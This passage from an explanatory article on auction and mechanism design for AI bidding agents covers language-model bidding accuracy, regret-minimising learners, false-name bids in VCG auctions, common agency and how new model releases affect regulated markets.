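| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| **GPT-4o** | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 54.9% | 38.2% |

In second-price auctions people tend to bid too much, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it. But when the item was worth the same amount to everyone and bidders could only estimate that amount, GPT-5-mini's bids in second-price auctions were off by 15%. The figures for people are estimates, because the researchers reconstructed individual bids from published averages.

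*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether simpler rules help. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder pays the price at which the previous one left, so the result is the same as in a second-price auction if everyone plays well. But the best strategy is easier to see. Suppose Alice values the item at 10. When the price is 5, she gets nothing by leaving, and she can't lose by staying as long as she leaves at 10. With a sealed bid, the best result of bidding 12 is better than the worst result of bidding 10, so she has to compare the two bids case by case. Economists call the clock auction *obviously strategy-proof* because bidders don't have to make that comparison.

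With values ranging from $0 to $49, four older models bid an average of $2.67 below their values in sealed auctions and only about $0.50 below in clock auctions. In the sealed auctions, they most often planned to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. The researchers also tested sealed auctions with various texts added to the prompt.

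| Text added to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens after winning and after losing** | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| **The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay** | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| **Consider the worst case for each bid** | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| **Think about the other bidders** | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| **Be averse to risk** | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Telling the models useful facts about the rules improved their bidding more than telling them to think harder, although the first two improvements narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for all 20 texts tested. The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. The texts that improved bidding didn't make the models more likely to state the payment rule correctly, and the worst-case instruction changed what they wrote but not how well they bid.

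Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of $0.03 under the standard description. Zhu and colleagues then described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, without changing the rule. GPT-5 was unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly worked out the best bid for that format, two thirds of its value. A strategy-proof rule therefore protects a principal only if the agent recognises it.

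### Agents that learn to bid

Many bidding agents learn from the results of repeated auctions instead of reasoning about the rules. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell such an agent what an item is worth to them. A user may gain by giving their own agent a false value, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's game of misreported production costs.

An agent's regret after T auctions is

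R = max_b Σ u(b, others' bids) − Σ u(actual bid, others' bids),

where u is the agent's payoff in one auction and both sums cover all T auctions. It is the difference between what the agent could have earned with the best single fixed bid b and what it did earn. An agent minimises regret if R/T approaches zero over time.

A bidding agent can learn how much to bid by using the multiplicative-weights algorithm. The agent starts with an equal weight on every possible bid up to its reported value. After each auction, it increases the weights of bids that would have earned more, then chooses its next bid at random with probabilities proportional to the weights.

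Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents both use this algorithm in a long series of second-price auctions, with values of 10 and 7.

1. Bob's agent sometimes bids 7, so Alice's agent learns that bids of 7 or less can lose. It soon bids above 7 every time.
2. All bids above 7 now earn Alice's agent the same amount, so it spreads its bids evenly between 7 and 10.
3. Bob's agent now earns nothing whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing before it has learned to always bid 7.
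4. It keeps making some lower bids, so Alice pays less than 7 on average.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove this result for two multiplicative-weights agents with fixed values. In a simulation with values of 1 and 0.5, the average price was about 0.27 instead of 0.5. This gives a user whose true value is 0.4 a reason to lie when the rival's value is 0.5. The user would always lose by reporting honestly. By reporting 1, the user always wins at an average price of about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 per auction. The item then goes to the user who values it less.

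This is consistent with the argument that honest bidding is dominant, which holds the other bids fixed. A false report to a learning agent changes how the rival's agent learns to bid. If both agents always bid their reported values, neither user would have a reason to lie. In earlier work, agents learned to bid honestly if they first bid at random for long enough.

In a first-price auction, the losing agent keeps receiving useful information. If Alice's agent bids much less than 7, Bob's agent can profit by bidding slightly more, and it learns to do so. This pushes the price up to about 7, so the users are effectively in an ordinary second-price auction and have no lasting reason to misreport.

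This result has conditions too. The two agents must be *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose bids that have done clearly worse than others in the past, and the overall pattern of bids must settle down. Kolumbus and Nisan believe the second condition is unnecessary for multiplicative weights, but have not proved it.

Agents that minimise regret can still reach uncompetitive prices, as the two sellers who always charge the same randomly drawn price showed. Similarly, two agents that both value the item at 1 have no regret if they always bid the same amount as each other, drawn with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. The average price is then only 0.46, when competition should push it close to 1.

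Honest reporting can also stop being optimal in first-price auctions for more than one item. In one example, two users with equal values compete for two advertising slots, and the lower slot gets half as many clicks. There is an equilibrium where one user exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other reports 54% of its true value. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both report honestly. Each user would rather be the one that exaggerates, but both lose money if both exaggerate.

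### One bidder with several names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several goods. The auctioneer allocates the goods to maximise total reported value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total value. If Alice values a single item at 10 and Bob values it at 7, her presence deprives Bob of 7 in value, so she pays 7, as before. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy if each bidder can bid under only one name.

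One principal can easily run several agents and register each as a separate bidder. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows how this can be profitable. Suppose Alice values each of two goods at 7 and both together at 14, while Bob values the pair at 12 and either good alone at 0.

- If Alice bids under one name, she wins both goods. Bob would have received 12 without her, so she pays 12 and gains 2.
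- If she uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different good, both win. Without either name, the others would get at most 12, and with it they get 7. Each name pays 5, so Alice pays 10 and gains 4.

She can do even better by having each name bid 12. If either name were absent, the others would get 12, the same as when it takes part, so each name pays nothing. Someone who valued the goods at almost nothing could use the same trick to win them instead of Bob.

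An auction is false-name-proof if bidding honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for several goods can be false-name-proof and always allocate the goods efficiently.

1. Suppose Alice wants only the first good and Carol wants only the second, each at 7, and Bob still offers 12 for the pair. Alice and Carol should win, because 14 is more than 12.
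2. Alice would still win if her value were just above 5. The auctioneer can't charge her more than about 5, since otherwise either an honest bidder with a value just above 5 would refuse to pay, or a bidder with a value of 7 would gain by reporting less. The same applies to Carol.
3. Now suppose Carol is absent and Alice wants both goods at 7 each. She could pose as two bidders and pay about 10 in total, so the auctioneer can't charge her more than this under one name.
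4. Finally, suppose Alice values the pair at only 11. Bob should win, but if she claims to value each good at 7, she gets both for about 10 and gains 1. Honesty is therefore not dominant.

Auctions that rule out false names can lose a lot of value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case total value in such an auction with m goods is at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible, or 20% with nine goods.

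Using false names can also raise what a bidder pays in VCG. If Bob wanted only one good and would pay 6 for it, Alice would pay 6 for both goods under one name but 12 under two. With two identical goods and two bidders who each want either one or both, Gafni and colleagues prove that honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one. This holds for any distribution of values per good that is the same for both types of bidder. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution.

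The false-name problem in VCG auctions comes from bidders who value goods more as a package than separately. According to *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, a bidder can't gain from using false names in VCG if each extra good adds less to the other bidders' combined value. For example, VCG is safe from false-name bidding when it sells identical units of computing time and every bidder values each extra unit less than the one before.

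In other cases, the auctioneer may have to check identities, but not necessarily everyone's. Conitzer (*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, 2007) works out when it is enough to check whether certain groups of bids came from different bidders, and to discard some if they did not. In the example with Bob, the auctioneer could check only the two winning names. Attestation would not replace this check, because it shows what software an agent runs, not who owns it. Conitzer and Yokoo (*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, 2010) note that organisations that want many users will avoid checks that discourage people from joining. They think combining better rules with other methods is the most promising approach.

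### Several principals dealing with one agent

The revelation principle assumes that only one principal sets the rules. If several principals offer contracts to the same agent, the agent knows their offers as well as its own preferences. A principal that asks only about the agent's preferences doesn't learn what the other principals have offered.

Suppose a shopping agent buys a laptop at a fixed price from one firm and can add office software from another. The software is worth $35 to the agent's user. The laptop firm also sells a version at the same price that comes with free basic software worth $10 but can't run the other firm's software. If the software firm charges more than $25, the agent will choose the version with free software. The software firm therefore charges $25, and the agent buys the ordinary laptop and the office software. If the laptop firm sold only the ordinary laptop,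 the software firm could charge $35.

The firms already know the user's preferences, so asking about them would be pointless. The second laptop in the contract keeps the software price down, even though nobody buys it. A contract based only on the user's preferences would contain just one laptop, and the lower software price would not be an equilibrium.

As Han and Xiong (2023) explain in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, Peters (2001) and Martimort and Stole (2002) addressed this problem for a single agent. They showed that principals need only offer menus like the laptop firm's, because the agent's choice reveals everything relevant about its preferences and the rival offers.

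With several agents, a contract might depend on rival contracts, which might depend on it in turn, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters (1999) solved this with a universal language in which agents can describe any rival's mechanism, but the language is very complex. In Yamashita's (2010) simpler approach, each principal lets the agents recommend a mechanism and uses the one most of them choose. If a rival changes its offer, the agents can recommend a response. This leads to another folk theorem, which predicts very little, like Tennenholtz's theorem for programs, because it permits any incentive-compatible outcome that gives each principal at least a certain minimum.

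Even the result about menus assumes that the agent's choice determines what each principal does. Han and Xiong show that the result fails when principals keep some discretion. In their example, two principals each choose 0 or 1, and the agent's payoff always equals principal 1's. The table lists principal 1's payoff first.

| | Principal 2 chooses 0 | Principal 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 chooses 0** | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
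| **Principal 1 chooses 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

With ordinary menus, both principals choosing 1 is not an equilibrium. Principal 2's menu would have to include 1, so principal 1 could deviate by offering only 0, and the agent would then pick 1 from principal 2's menu to get a payoff of 8. But suppose principal 2's contract lets it wait to see principal 1's offer. It will choose 1 if principal 1 has committed to 1, and 0 if principal 1 has committed to 0. Principal 1 then does best by committing to 1, and everyone gets a payoff of 1.

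Such outcomes require richer contracts, in which the agent chooses a menu for each principal and recommends an option from it, and the principal makes the final choice. But if all offers and messages are private, letting the principals choose adds no new outcomes, because they learn nothing before they do so.

### A new model that nobody uses

A regulator may choose good rules for the agents available today, and a developer may then release a new agent. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* uses data from GLEE, the bargaining benchmark that Madmon and Tennenholtz also used, to measure how much such a release could matter. The data cover 80,100 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among 13 models.

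In the study, two users, Alice and Bob, each choose a model, and a regulator chooses the rules to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The regulator can decide, for instance, whether the agents may exchange messages, how many rounds they have and what they know about each other. For every set of available models and every set of rules, the researchers computed the Nash equilibria between the users. They then added one model at a time, which gave 53,079 possible releases for each type of game and each goal.

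In one bargaining example with four available models, the regulator wants a fair division, so it keeps each side's discount factor private. This gives a perfect fairness score of 1. The next table shows what happens when Gemini 1.5 Pro becomes available.

| | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Does anyone use the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 | Not available |
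| **After it, under the old rules** | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Yes, Alice |
| **After it, under new rules** | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 | No |

The regulator makes the discount factors public because Alice would use the new model under the old rules. Under the new rules nobody uses it, but Alice is still better off than before the release and Bob is worse off. The researchers call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect. A developer could therefore help Alice by releasing a model that she never uses.

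When the regulator wanted fairness, 25% of the bargaining releases that helped one user and hurt the other worked in this way. The figure rose to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. The regulator could ban the new model, but it may get a better score by banning a different one and changing the rules, so a release has more ways to affect the result. The effect became less common only when the regulator could ban many models.

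After 43% to 53% of model releases, the old rules were no longer the best. This may overstate how often a real regulator would need to act, because the simulated regulator knows every payoff and changes the rules for any improvement, however small. The models are also old, and the study does not show that the effect has occurred in a real market. Still, it suggests that regulators should review market rules when important new models appear, even ones that few people adopt.

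### Choosing rules for AI bidders

The best auction format depends on how the agents choose their bids. For capable language models, a second-price auction with a plain description of the payment rule should work well, while a clock auction is safer for weaker models. If the bidders are learning algorithms competing for one item, a first-price auction gives their users less reason to misreport their values. The operator could instead run a second-price auction and let users enter their values directly, so that no algorithm has to learn the best bid. Identity checks are most useful when some bidders want packages of goods.

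None of these measures stops bidders from coordinating, and a strategy-proof auction can make it easier. Suppose Alice and Bob, with values of 10 and 7, agree that Bob will bid 0 in a second-price auction. Alice still bids 10, wins and pays nothing. Bob has no reason to break the agreement, because he would have to bid more than 10 to win and would then lose 3. In a first-price auction, Alice would have to bid close to 0 to benefit, so Bob could win by bidding slightly more and gain almost 7. The agreement would then need other support, such as the threat that Alice will retaliate in future auctions.

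If one platform bids for both Alice and Bob, the first-price format no longer protects the seller, because the platform controls Bob's bid too. A fine large enough to satisfy Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's condition could still deter the platform, if the seller or a regulator can detect the coordination. A minimum price is simpler and doesn't require anyone to prove coordination. If the seller sets it at 6, Alice pays at least 6 whether Bob's low bid comes from an agreement, a shared platform or a learning agent that stopped learning too early. Honest bidding also remains a dominant strategy for bidders who act alone. But the item goes unsold if nobody values it at 6 or more, even if the seller would have accepted less.
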